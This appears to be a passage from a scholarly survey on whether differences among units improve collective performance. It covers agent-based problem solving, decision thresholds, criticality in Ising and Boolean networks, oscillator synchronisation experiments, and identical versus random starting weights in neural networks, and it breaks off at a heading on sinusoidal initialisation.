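Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found a fault in the measure. It compares lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different, although all three agents have the same steps. A better measure is coverage, the number of different steps that a group has between its members. A group with more steps to try is less likely to get stuck. On one of their landscapes, the nine best agents had only five different steps between them (2,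 4, 5, 6 and 12), whereas nine random agents would have about eleven of the twelve possible steps on average. The researchers also built groups, without any randomness, to cover as many steps as possible, and these did significantly better than random groups. Singer put this conclusion into the title of a separate paper, *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability*. This seems a convincing answer to Thompson on this point.

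### When the best agents win

Grim and colleagues repeated the original comparison on 1,000 random landscapes, with groups of nine. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the groups of best agents 92.53, and the random group scored higher on 97.6 per cent of the landscapes. But they doubted that the best agents were experts. Steps 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best agents on one landscape and in none of the best on the next two. Neighbouring points on a random landscape have unrelated values, so an agent that does well is lucky, and its success doesn't carry over to other landscapes. An expert on fuel efficiency, by contrast, should be able to judge next year's cars too.

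They therefore made the landscapes smoother by giving random heights only to some points and drawing straight lines between them. At a smoothing factor of 5, the random points are five steps apart on average. Above a factor of 4, the best agents slightly outscored the random groups (0.760 to 0.756 at a factor of 6, on a scale from 0 to 1). Agents that did well on one landscape now also tended to do well on others. Nearly all of the best agents had a step of 1, which helps in climbing a slope, and most also had a step of 12, which can jump across a valley.

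Random groups regained the lead when agents had more possible steps to choose from. At a smoothing factor of 8, this happened once steps could be as long as 24. As a rough rule, random groups won when the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor. Group size also mattered, with the best agents winning in small groups and random agents in large ones. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* likewise concludes that random groups tend to search more widely than groups of experts when the landscape is rugged enough and many heuristics are available.

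The simulation therefore supports the best-result reading for problems with little regularity, many possible methods, and solutions whose value everyone judges alike. That last condition often fails outside a model. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) argues that scientists may share all their evidence and still disagree about which approach is better. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the simulation and a related model. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that neither model gives reliable evidence of when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a study of groups choosing between two options, summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability when groups estimated a quantity, but ability tended to matter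 more when they solved difficult technical or mathematical problems.

### Hasty and careful deciders

Time plays no part in averaging or relay search. Karamched, Stickler and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity Improves Speed and Accuracy in Social Networks*, model a group whose members each choose between two options, one of them correct, and can decide at any time. Each member privately collects noisy evidence and decides when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. Everyone sees the others' decisions, but not their evidence. A member who decides alone with threshold θ, measured on a logarithmic scale, is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), or 73 per cent for θ = 1.

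Suppose everyone in a large group has the same threshold. Somebody decides early, when the others have little evidence and are almost evenly split in which way they lean. The decision convinces everyone who already leaned that way, about half of the group. The rest then count how many followed. Slightly more members lean towards the truth than away from it, so slightly more than half follow a correct decision and slightly less than half follow a wrong one. In a large group this small imbalance is strong evidence, and the remaining members all decide correctly.

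After a wrong first decision, about half of the members are wrong. With θ = 1, the first decision is wrong 27 per cent of the time, so a member is right about 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent alone. In this model, differences in private evidence are therefore enough for members with identical make-up to gain from each other.

A mixture of hasty members, who have a low threshold for deciding, and careful ones does better. One of the hasty members will almost certainly decide first. That decision convinces about half of the other hasty members, but few of the careful ones, who know that it rests on little evidence. The careful members then decide based on how many of the hasty ones followed. This count is not informative enough to convince them if there are too few hasty members, but if there are too many, a wrong first decision misleads a large part of the group.

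For the best share of hasty members, Karamched and colleagues derive approximately

4π × θ_careful × ln N / (N × θ_hasty²)

In a group of 15,000 with thresholds of 1 and 0.5, about 3 per cent of the members are hasty. A wrong first decision then misleads only about half of these hasty members, or 1.6 per cent of the group, instead of about half of the whole group. The first decision also comes about two and a half times sooner than if everyone were careful.

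The advantage disappears if the members don't know that they differ. When each member assumes that the others share their threshold, the careful members give a hasty decision too much weight. About half the group follows it, and the mixed group behaves like one made up entirely of hasty members.

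## Simulations and laboratory oscillators: unlike units near critical states and in synchrony

In the model of hasty and careful deciders, a mixture of thresholds made a group both faster and more accurate. Physicists have studied similar mixtures in much simpler units, which switch on and off or swing back and forth according to a fixed rule. In a simulation, a researcher can set exactly how much the units differ, including not at all. Most of this work concerns either the critical state, on the border between order and disorder, or synchrony, in which all the units move together.

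### Why a critical state might be useful

Suppose a hundred lamps each switch on or off depending on the states of a few others. If the system is strongly ordered, the lamps settle into a fixed pattern, and flipping one by hand has no lasting effect. The pattern is stable, but it can't store anything new. If the system is chaotic, flipping one lamp soon changes most of the others, so any stored pattern is quickly lost. In a critical state, near the border between order and chaos, the change spreads to some of the lamps but not most of them. Sánchez-Puig, Zapata and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity extends criticality*, argue that evolution should favour critical states because they balance robustness and adaptability in this way.

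A uniform model is critical only at one temperature or one number of connections, so a cell or a brain would have to tune itself very precisely to stay there. Some physicists argue that certain systems drift to the critical point on their own, but Sánchez-Puig and colleagues consider this explanation too specific to cover every case. They propose that differences among the units widen the critical region, so no fine tuning is needed.

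### Unequal temperatures and unequal connections

They tested the idea on the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Its atoms sit on a square grid whose edges wrap round, and each points up or down. Neighbours that point the same way have less energy. The simulation picks an atom at random and calculates the energy E that turning it over would add. The atom turns over if E is zero or negative, and otherwise with probability e^(−E/T), where T is the temperature. The uniform model passes from order to disorder at about T = 2.27. At that temperature, an atom that agrees with three of its four neighbours has E = 4 and turns over in 17 per cent of attempts.

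Sánchez-Puig and colleagues then gave each atom its own temperature, drawn at random around the same mean. The atom in the example turns over in 2 per cent of attempts at a temperature of 1, but in 37 per cent at a temperature of 4.

To detect critical behaviour, they used a score that is low for both frozen and fully random behaviour. Take a unit that is on (or points up) for a fraction p of the time. Its information I and its score C are:

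I = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

C = 4 × I × (1 − I)

| Fraction of time on (p) | Information (I) | Score (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the uniform Ising model, C is highest near the transition and rises and falls with the correlation between atoms. With unequal temperatures, the peak moved and C stayed high over a wider range of mean temperatures.

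The second test used random Boolean networks, which are simple models of genes that switch one another on and off. Each node takes input from K other nodes and looks up its next state in a random table. If each table entry is "on" with probability p, changing one input changes the node's output with probability 2p(1 − p), the chance that two entries differ. Each node feeds K others on average, so changing one node changes an average of K × 2p(1 − p) nodes in the next step. The border between order and chaos is where this average equals 1, which happens at K = 2 when p = ½. Three example networks of 40 nodes scored 0.06 for K = 1, 0.995 for K = 2 and 0.47 for K = 5.

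Sánchez-Puig and colleagues varied the nodes in two ways. In some networks, nodes had very unequal numbers of connections. In others, nodes updated at different speeds, and the more nodes a node affected, the more slowly it updated. Unequal connections widened the range of K that gave a high score, while unequal speeds mostly moved that range towards higher K. Networks with both had the widest range.

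### A wider critical state or a blurred one

Part of this gain follows arithmetically from Jensen's inequality. Where a curve bends upwards (is convex), the average of its values at two points is higher than its value at their midpoint. Where it bends downwards (is concave), the average is lower. Differences among units therefore raise an average score in convex regions and lower it in concave ones.

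The 2022 preprint reverses this rule, saying that heterogeneity is better for concave functions. The curve of the score C is convex for units that are on between about 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Units at 30 and 70 per cent score 0.42 each, whereas two units at 50 per cent, the same average, score 0. Near its peak, at about 11 per cent, the curve is concave. Units at 1 and 21 per cent score 0.30 and 0.77, an average of 0.53, whereas two units at 11 per cent score 1 each. The preprint's own calculation found that unlike units scored higher in roughly the convex range, so the mistake affects the stated rule but not the simulations.

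The calculation doesn't depend on any interaction between the units. A coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time scores almost exactly 1, although its tosses don't influence one another and it has no border between order and chaos. In *Temporal, structural, and functional heterogeneities extend criticality and antifragility* (López-Díaz, Sánchez-Puig and Gershenson, 2022), the score of a Boolean network is the average of its nodes' scores, each calculated from that node's own history. A network can therefore score highly because its nodes are individually biased towards on or off, whatever state the network as a whole is in.

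Their own extension of the model illustrates the problem. They gave each node its own p, drawn from a triangular distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of ½, which also broadened the range of high scores. In a network that differs only in this way, the average of 2p(1 − p) falls from 0.5 to about 0.417, so the border moves only from K = 2 to K = 2.4. At K = 6 one changed node still changes about 2.5 others, so such a network is chaotic, however high its average score. From about K = 6 upwards, networks of 100 nodes scored highest when their nodes differed in bias, connections and speed at once.

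Averaging unlike units can therefore produce a broad curve without a broad critical state, so the curves of C are weak evidence that heterogeneity widens the critical region. To tell a wider critical region from a curve broadened by averaging, we need to measure something the whole network does, such as how it responds to a faint signal. López-Díaz and colleagues also measured whether random disturbances raised a network's score, a property they call antifragility, and found the largest gains in uniform networks with particular settings.

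### Cautious units make excitable ones more sensitive

The main model simulated in *Diversity improves performance in excitable networks* has 5,000 units, each randomly connected to about 50 others. A unit is quiet, active or recovering. In each one-millisecond step, active units start to recover, and recovering units become quiet with probability ½. A quiet unit becomes active if an outside stimulus hits it, or if enough signals arrive from active neighbours at once. Each signal gets through with probability λ, the coupling strength. Units with threshold 1 need one signal, and units with threshold 2 need two.

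The stimuli arrive at a rate h, and the network's output is the share of its units that are active. A very faint stimulus barely changes the output, and a very strong one saturates it. Let h₀.₁ and h₀.₉ be the stimulus rates at which the output has covered 10 and 90 per cent of its possible rise. The dynamic range, in decibels, is:

Δ = 10 log₁₀(h₀.₉ / h₀.₁)

Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. A single unit that follows these rules without neighbours has a dynamic range of about 16 decibels, because h₀.₉ is about 43 times h₀.₁.

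Neighbours can widen this range considerably by amplifying faint stimuli. If the coupling is too weak, the response to a faint stimulus dies out. If it is too strong, activity continues even without a stimulus and masks the faint ones. The range is widest at the critical coupling in between. In a network of threshold-1 units, each active unit sends out 50 signals, of which 50λ get through, so the critical coupling is roughly 1/50, or 0.02. If half the units have threshold 2, a single signal can't activate them, so the critical coupling roughly doubles to 0.04.

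In a network with equal numbers of both kinds, the best dynamic range of the threshold-1 units was about 15 decibels wider than that of the threshold-2 units. It was also wider than in a network of only threshold-1 units. The less sensitive threshold-2 units encode stimulus strength poorly, but they suppress self-sustained activity. This allows stronger coupling, which amplifies faint stimuli more.

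The best mixture had many more threshold-2 units. A rough calculation shows why the gain there is so large. Let F be the share of active units. At the critical coupling each active unit on average activates one other, apart from a small loss when signals reach units that are busy or coincide at the same unit. This loss is proportional to F². In a uniform threshold-1 network, activity therefore settles at the level where the stimulus makes up for the loss:

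h = cF²

Threshold-2 units respond to pairs of signals, and the number of pairs is also proportional to F². At one particular mixture their contribution cancels the loss. Only a smaller loss proportional to F³ remains:

h = c′F³

If c and c′ are both 1, reaching an activity of 1 per cent takes a stimulus of 0.0001 in the uniform network but only 0.000001 in the mixed one.

This mixture, together with its critical coupling, is the tricritical point, where two kinds of transition meet. With fewer threshold-2 units, self-sustained activity grows smoothly from zero as the coupling passes its critical value, and with more of them, it jumps. In the simulations, the dynamic range was widest at the tricritical point, and sensitivity there was more than 100 times greater than in the uniform threshold-1 network. The critical coupling there was 0.1075, which on the rough estimate above corresponds to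 about four threshold-2 units in every five.

The advantage also appeared in networks with more than two kinds of unit. When thresholds were spread over many values, dynamic ranges reached about 40 decibels, and the whole network sometimes had a wider range than any of its subgroups. Making a fifth of the units inhibitory, so that their signals stopped others from firing, changed little.

These results revive an old explanation of how animals sense stimuli that vary enormously in strength. According to recruitment theory, sensory neurons that each cover a narrow range together cover a wide one. That would require the number of receptors per neuron to vary by several orders of magnitude, which experiments have not found. In the model, small differences in threshold are enough, because interactions between the units magnify their effect.

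The simulations support the best-result reading, on which a mixed group can reach a standard that a uniform group can't. They don't support the universal reading, because a uniform network at its critical coupling already has a wider range than a single unit. The simulations tested the best-result reading only against uniform networks with thresholds of 1 or 2 and the same kind of random wiring, and different wiring could also improve a uniform network.

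### Griffiths phases

Uneven wiring can help by producing a Griffiths phase, named after the physicist Robert Griffiths. If some clusters in a network are more densely connected than the rest, then at a certain coupling strength activity may not sustain itself across the network as a whole but still last a long time within those clusters. Larger clusters are rarer but stay active longer. If each extra unit in a cluster makes clusters of that size half as common and doubles the time they stay active, then the number of clusters still active halves each time the elapsed time t doubles, and total activity falls in proportion to 1/t.

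Activity normally fades as a power law, such as 1/t, only at the critical point. Away from that point, activity in a uniform network fades exponentially, which is much faster in the long run. In a Griffiths phase, power-law fading occurs over a whole range of couplings, with a different exponent at each. For instance, if each extra unit triples the duration instead of doubling it, activity falls roughly as 1/t^0.63.

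Torres, Copelli and Gollo (2026), in *From Heterogeneity to Function*, looked for this behaviour in networks with a hierarchical structure like that of many brains. They simulated 13,122 neurons in groups of six. Every three groups formed a larger group, and this pattern repeated at each level, with sparser connections at higher levels. All the neurons followed the same rule but differed in their connections. In the terms used so far, these are acquired differences that come from position.

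The researchers varied how quickly the connections thinned out from level to level. In the denser of two networks that they compared closely, activity began to sustain itself at one sharply defined coupling, while in the sparser one it fluctuated widely and faded slowly over a broad range of couplings. In another comparison, with networks of a slightly different shape, the dynamic range had a narrow peak in the densely wired network and broader, higher peaks in the sparse ones.

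Torres and colleagues examined individual modules and found that, at the same overall coupling, activity sustained itself in some but died out in others. They conclude that the broad regime consists of many local regimes side by side rather than one stretched transition. A network-wide average would blur these regimes together. The network as a whole still benefited from the mixture, because stronger stimuli activated additional modules and so output kept rising over a wider range of input. However, no setting made every part of the network critical.

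When Torres and colleagues stimulated only one group of six neurons, the dynamic range of the whole network narrowed if the network was homogeneous but widened if it was heterogeneous. In both cases, it was widest when they stimulated an intermediate group of 162 neurons. The modules that receive the stimulus soon saturate, while the others remain sensitive to further increases. A stimulus that reaches every module leaves none of them sensitive, and one that reaches very few neurons doesn't engage enough of the network.

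These comparisons don't isolate the effect of heterogeneity, however, because the networks also differed in density. Neurons in the homogeneous network had 198 incoming connections on average, and those in the heterogeneous one had 7.7. The model also leaves out inhibition and the way neurons tire. Uneven units may also not be the only route to extended criticality. *The Synergistic Route to Stretched Criticality* describes a mechanism with Griffiths-like slow dynamics, which its summary attributes to higher-order interactions (among more than two units at once) or to nonlinear rules between pairs.

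Wu, Chialvo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Griffiths Phase in Heterogeneous Human Brain Networks*, added built-in differences to a model of 246 brain regions, with connections estimated from scans. Each region becomes active when its input exceeds a threshold, which is a shared baseline plus an adjustment for the region and its lobe. A single number sets the size of these adjustments, and when it is 0 all the regions have the same threshold.

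Wu and colleagues then looked at avalanches, the cascades in which one active region sets off others. With equal thresholds, avalanche sizes followed a power law only in a narrow range of baselines. With the adjustments set to about 6, they did so over a much wider range. At 8.6, the lobes began to synchronise at points too scattered to match the scans, and very large adjustments generally turned the most excitable regions into hubs that kept their neighbours constantly active. Moderate differences also gave the best match to the pattern of correlations between regions in real brains.

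Wu and colleagues used the model to derive the levels of synchrony that correspond to the Griffiths phase, and placed about 78 per cent of 990 people inside it. Two features of the method weaken this figure. The phase's boundaries depend on how closely avalanche sizes must follow a power law, and Wu and colleagues describe their cut-off as ad hoc. They also calculated the threshold adjustments from the average synchrony in the same people's scans, so part of the agreement between model and brains comes from the method itself.

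People in the middle of the phase did best on memory, but general cognitive ability was higher in people whose brains were more synchronised, and processing speed was higher in those whose brains were less synchronised. These results are all correlations across people.

### Oscillators that agree only when they differ

Synchrony seems a much less promising place to look for a benefit from differences. Suppose two oscillators pull on each other with strength K, and one naturally runs faster than the other by Δω. In the simplest model, the lead φ of the faster one changes at the rate

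dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

The two oscillators can lock into a common rhythm only if φ stops changing, which requires Δω to be no larger than K. If K is 1 and Δω is 0.5, they lock with the faster one 30 degrees ahead. If Δω is 1.2, they never lock. Identical oscillators synchronize best in this model, and researchers long expected this to hold generally.

*Symmetric States Requiring System Asymmetry* (Nishikawa and Motter, 2016) describes networks in which the opposite is true. The oscillators form a ring, and each receives a stronger influence from one neighbour than from the other. All of them also affect one another's timing in a way that tends to push them apart. Each oscillator i has a constant bᵢ that sets how fast it returns to its normal amplitude after a disturbance. The oscillators can always move in unison, because the influences between them vanish when they do, but they may not return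 to unison after a small disturbance. A small deviation changes over time roughly as e^(Λt), so the synchronous state is stable if Λ is negative and unstable if it is positive.

In the networks they highlight, Λ is positive whenever all the oscillators have the same b, so identical oscillators never stay synchronised. Some sets of unequal values make Λ negative. For a ring of three, one of the best sets is about 2.560, 2.575 and 4.495. In a simulation with seven oscillators, identical ones drifted apart, then returned to unison on their own after the researchers switched them to unequal values.

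A small random push would not be enough in these examples, since the stable combinations lie well away from equal values. They therefore support the built-in reading more strongly than the coin-flipping processors or Turing's cells, which needed only a slight disturbance to become different. But the result holds only when the two directions round the ring have unequal strength, and most ways of making the oscillators different do not help. The oscillators also don't specialise, since their differences serve to make them all do the same thing.

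Zhang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Asymmetry-Induced Synchronization in Oscillator Networks*, set two conditions for saying that a network needs differences among its units to synchronize. Synchrony must not be stable in any version with identical units, and it must be stable in at least one version with unlike units. The network must also be symmetric, so that every unit occupies an equivalent position. Otherwise, differences among the units might only make up for differences in their connections.

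One of Zhang, Nishikawa and Motter's examples is closer to collective problem-solving than a shared rhythm is. Three agents have to reach agreement, and each consists of two parts joined by a one-way link. They settle on a common state if one agent's link points the opposite way from the other two, but never if all three links point the same way, whichever way that is. The researchers found that this need for a difference was common in the class of layered networks they studied, but their proof that it occurs covers units with a fixed set of possible internal links. Agents with some other internal design might agree without differing.

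### Three generators and sixteen wires

Molnar, Nishikawa and Motter (2020), in *Network experiment demonstrates converse symmetry breaking*, tested the idea with three small electrical generators connected in a symmetrical circuit and run at 100 hertz. In the state they studied, all three generators run at the same frequency, each a third of a cycle apart from the next. They chose the three best-matched generators from eight of the same model. Brakes on the shafts let them change the damping, which slows a generator down when it strays from the common frequency.

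Their theory predicted Λ = −1.46 for the best equal damping, 3.76 for all three generators, and Λ = −1.67 for damping of 3.69, 3.68 and 5.18. Both values are negative, so the generators should synchronise in both cases, but they should recover faster with unequal damping. After one unit of time, a disturbance would shrink to about 23 per cent of its size with equal damping and about 19 per cent with unequal damping.

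The brakes couldn't reproduce these values exactly. The researchers compared nearly equal damping (about 3.4, 3.6 and 3.5) with unequal damping (about 3.4, 3.6 and 5.0), recording each set-up for about an hour and a half. The unequal set-up was more stable on average, with Λ lower by about 0.165, close to the predicted difference of 0.21. But they calculated Λ from the measured state of the generators, using the same model that made the prediction, and did not time the recovery from disturbances.

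The experiment by itself also does not show that differences are required. They can be required only when noise is present. For instance, if the noise is strong enough that the generators stay synchronised only when Λ is below −1.5, the best equal damping fails and the best unequal damping succeeds. With much weaker noise both work, and with much stronger noise neither does.

These differences were carefully chosen, but Zhang, Ocampo-Espindola and colleagues (2021) showed in *Random heterogeneity outperforms design in network synchronization* that random ones can also work if signals take time to travel between oscillators. They simulated a ring of 18 oscillators with such a delay. Identical oscillators that started nearly in step lost synchrony and became chaotic. When each had a slightly different natural speed, drawn at random, the oscillators stayed close together and settled on exactly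 the same frequency.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 random draws at each level of difference. Small differences made the synchronous state less unstable, and at intermediate levels almost every draw stabilised it. Larger differences made synchrony impossible. They also tested differences designed to let the oscillators synchronise perfectly, but these stabilised synchrony only when they were several times larger than the random differences that did so.

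The physical test used 16 nickel wires in sulphuric acid. As the metal dissolves, the current through each wire rises and falls rhythmically. Zhang and colleagues placed the wires in a four-by-four arrangement and adjusted the voltage of each according to the earlier currents of its neighbours, with a delay of about three quarters of a cycle. They made the wires more or less alike by changing the resistor attached to each one. The wires fell out of step when the resistors were equal, but their currents stayed much closer together when the resistors differed. The mismatch was smallest at an intermediate level of difference. Five further pairs of experiments, each with a new random set of resistors, gave the same result.

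Even the wires with equal resistors differed slightly, so the claim about identical units rests on the simulations. The delay also matters, because wires coupled with no delay, or with a delay of a full cycle, synchronised in step. The researchers chose a delay at which synchrony fails and a coupling strength near the point of failure, so a small improvement in stability could have a visible effect.

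### When differences destroy synchrony

Elsewhere, differences disrupt synchrony, as the two-oscillator model predicts. In *Breaking Synchrony by Heterogeneity in Complex Networks*, Denker, Timme and colleagues simulated oscillators that send a pulse each time they complete a cycle. The pulse arrives after a short delay and shifts the cycles of the receiving oscillators. If all the oscillators receive the same total input, they can fire in perfect unison. Denker and colleagues then made the connections unequal in strength.

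Slightly unequal connections replaced the unison with a sequence in which the oscillators fired one after another, in the same order every cycle. The more unequal the connections, the longer the sequence lasted. When it lasted about as long as the delay, it broke down and the oscillators fired irregularly. A sequence shorter than the delay ends before any of its pulses arrive, but in a longer one the earliest pulses reach oscillators that have not yet fired and disrupt the order. In a fully connected network the sequence breaks down when it is as long as the delay, but in a random network with 40 connections per oscillator it can last up to about 22 per cent longer than the delay.

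A network can still function after its units stop firing in unison. Denker and colleagues could predict the firing order from the connections and could also choose connections that produced any order they wanted. Unequal connections would help a network that needs to generate a precise sequence, but not one that has to fire all at once.

In the examples that Denker and colleagues simulated, identical oscillators already return to unison after a disturbance, so they don't need differences to stabilize them, and even slight differences make them fall out of unison. The nickel-wire results differ because Zhang and colleagues started from a state that identical oscillators cannot maintain. Even there, differences helped only up to a point.

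## Training neural networks from identical, patterned and random starting weights

The proofs about identical units predict that a neural network whose units all start with equal weights can't learn any task that needs different units. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers, and have also tried starting weights that differ between units but aren't random.

### Two jobs of random starting weights

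Besides making the hidden units different, random starting weights keep signals at a usable size as they pass through the network.

Signal size matters in deep networks, where the outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next. Suppose each unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with mean zero and variance σ², and replaces a negative sum with zero. The mean square of the sum is nσ² times the mean square of the inputs. About half of the sums are negative, so replacing them with zero halves this figure. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square of the signal by:

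nσ² / 2

With 100 inputs and σ² = 0.01, the factor is ½, and the mean square shrinks to about a billionth of its starting value after 30 layers. With σ² = 0.04, the factor is 2, and the mean square grows about a billionfold over the same depth. It stays constant only if σ² = 2/n, which is 0.02 here. This rule is called He or Kaiming initialisation, after Kaiming He, whose team proposed it in 2015. The slopes that gradient descent uses can shrink or grow in a similar way, because the calculation passes errors back through the same layers.

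*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) cites a result from He et al. in which the same network learned from one kind of random starting weights but not from another. Both kinds made the units different from one another, so the size of the signals probably caused the failure.

Setting every weight to the same value is therefore a poor test of whether units must differ, because it usually disrupts the signals too. A fair test needs a network whose units are identical but whose signals are not disrupted.

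### ConstNet

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, built such a network. They began with a simpler test, in which a network with one hidden layer learned to recognise handwritten digits. Groups of hidden units started with the same incoming weights but different random outgoing weights. The different outgoing weights did not separate these copies well enough, although they had done so in the two-unit network earlier. Errors increased as the number of distinct units fell, and some networks did worse with the copies than without them. In the first version of the study, *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry, 2019), this disadvantage disappeared when 1 per cent of each copy's weights came from its own random draw.

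The main experiment used a deep image classifier called ConstNet. In most of its layers, the network calculates a correction and adds it to the layer's input:

output = input + W × g(input)

Here g is a fixed operation that, among other things, replaces negative values with zero. All the weights W start at zero, so each of these layers passes its input on unchanged, and signals neither grow nor fade however deep the network is. The first layer averages the red, green and blue values of a picture and sends the same grey picture to every feature. (A feature is a unit that applies the same weights at every position in the picture.) Where the network widens, the new features start as averages of the old ones, so they are identical too. ConstNet therefore starts with no difference between the features in a layer.

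Blumenfeld and colleagues trained their network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time.

| Network | Starting features | What can separate the features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design (Wide-ResNet) | Random | Starting weights | 95.77% |
| ConstNet | Random | Starting weights | 95.40% |
| ConstNet | Identical | Rounding noise and 1% dropout | 95.46% |
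| ConstNet | Identical | Rounding noise | 95.37% |
| ConstNet | Identical | Nothing | 24.79% |

Dropout switches off a few randomly chosen units at each training step. Rounding noise comes from the graphics processor, the chip that does the calculations. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round after every addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. For example, a computer that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits each sum between thousands of parallel lanes, and by default the order in which it combines their results can vary. Two identical features can therefore receive very slightly different corrections.

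Training strongly magnifies small changes, which makes it less surprising that these differences are enough. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth can have the same effect as redrawing all of them. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), the standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.02 with rounding noise alone and 0.027 when the starting weights and the order of the images also varied. The units in both studies already differed, so the results show only that training is sensitive to small changes, not that it separates identical units.

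Shuffling the images does not make identical features differ, because every feature receives the same images. Without noise, ConstNet's features stayed identical and together did no more than a single feature could. The network still learned something, so its accuracy was above 10 per cent. In the 2019 version, which used a higher learning rate (a larger step size), the deterministic network stayed at exactly 10.0 per cent.

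By the end of training with noise, the features in almost every layer differed from one another about as much as those of a ConstNet that had started from random weights. Identical and random starts also gave similar accuracy on two other image collections, at 77.0 and 76.4 per cent respectively on one and 87.4 and 87.5 per cent on the other, though each figure comes from only two runs.

Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021) independently replicated the central result in *ZerO Initialization*, applying the ConstNet start to two standard image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the smaller one reached 27.6 per cent accuracy with deterministic computation and 94.6 per cent with rounding noise, and the larger one reached 28.4 and 95.1 per cent.

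### When the noise works too slowly

The figures in the table come from 300 passes through the training images. With 200 passes, rounding noise did not reliably separate the features. On the same graphics card, about a third of the runs separated them too late to catch up with the others. On a newer card, more than half of the runs ended below 80 per cent accuracy. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which normally makes little difference to image classifiers, cut the average accuracy to 38.6 per cent.

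Adding dropout of 0.1 per cent brought all three set-ups back to between 94.6 and 94.8 per cent. Networks trained with dropout but without rounding noise reached only about 93 per cent, because Blumenfeld and colleagues had not applied dropout to the first layer, whose features therefore stayed identical. Applying dropout to every layer closed the gap.

Even when they trained successfully, networks with identical starting weights were usually a few passes through the data behind those with random weights. They also failed at some high learning rates where networks with random weights still trained. A network can recover from identical features, but starting with random weights removes the risk that it won't, without slowing training.

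### LeakyNet

With their second network, LeakyNet, Blumenfeld and colleagues showed that healthy signals and a source of noise are not always enough.

LeakyNet has no added corrections. It keeps signals intact with the "leaky" rule, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Applying the rule, multiplying by −100 and applying the rule again changes only a number's sign. For example, 3 stays 3, then becomes −300, then −3. Starting from −3, the same steps give −0.03, then 3, then 3 again. Pairs of layers that start with these weights therefore pass on every signal at full size.

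The features still all start out identical, but there are two ways to connect them from layer to layer. In a pass-through layer, each feature takes its value from one feature in the layer before. In an averaging layer, each takes the average of all of them. The two kinds of layer give exactly the same output while the features are identical, but different outputs once noise has started to separate them. If four features have the values 10.2, 9.9, 10.1 and 9.8, a pass-through layer keeps the four values, but an averaging layer turns them all into 10.0. Noise then has to separate the features again in later layers.

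Rounding noise was available to all the networks in the next table. The dissimilarity score, averaged over the layers at the end of training, is 0 for identical features and 1 for unrelated ones.

| Averaging layers (out of 13) | Accuracy | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.05% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 94.34% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 93.47% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 87.85% | 0.79 |
| 7 | 44.89% | 0.52 |
| 13 | 29.77% | 0.21 |

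With five or more averaging layers, at least one layer finished training with practically identical features. When every layer averaged, the features were still alike after the first thousand training steps. Blumenfeld and colleagues also combined averaging and pass-through within layers, and every share of pass-through they tested worked equally well. So the differences between features need some path through the network, but that path can be narrow.

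LeakyNet reached 95.57 per cent with random weights, about 1.2 points more than with the best identical start, so the recovery was less complete than in ConstNet.

### Different without being random

ConstNet removes randomness and difference together. ZerO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, removes only the randomness. Layers that keep the same width start as pass-through layers. Layers that widen the network use a Hadamard matrix, a grid of ones and minus ones with a fixed pattern. If three inputs feed four units, the weights, apart from a scaling factor, are:

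- unit 1: 1, 1, 1
- unit 2: 1, −1, 1
- unit 3: 1, 1, −1
- unit 4: 1, −1, −1

This method uses no random numbers, yet no two units start alike. A simpler method would pass the three inputs to three units and give the fourth only zeros. Zhao and colleagues proved that this permanently limits the network. With 784 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, 1,264 units would initially output zero, and training could never use more than 784 independent directions, however wide the hidden layers were.

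ZerO performed about as well as random weights. Over ten runs each, its average error on CIFAR-10 was 5.13 per cent, against 5.15 per cent with He initialisation. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the averages were 23.43 and 23.46 per cent. ZerO's results varied less from run to run.

The difference looks larger in a test on small language models. Random starting weights and ZerO did about equally well in models with up to eight layers, but with 10 and 20 layers, training from random weights broke down while ZerO kept working. The failure reflects the particular random recipe more than randomness itself, since OPEN-1B, a 24-layer language model, learned from random-looking weights without this problem.

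In *IDInit*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) fill the extra units with copies of the pass-through pattern instead of zeros. Copies would bring back the problem of identical features, so the researchers, citing the ConstNet work, add random noise of about one millionth to the weights. They report an average gain of 0.55 per cent over random starts on ImageNet, and 11.3 per cent less computation when training BERT-Base, a 2018 language model.

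Some researchers impose a pattern on only part of a network. Language models contain weights that determine how strongly each word attends to each other word. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) reports that models which read whole passages at once reached their final loss up to 75 per cent faster when these weights started mirror-symmetric. This roughly means that two words initially attend to each other equally. The symmetry is within a table of weights and doesn't make the units interchangeable.

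### Sinusoidal initialisation

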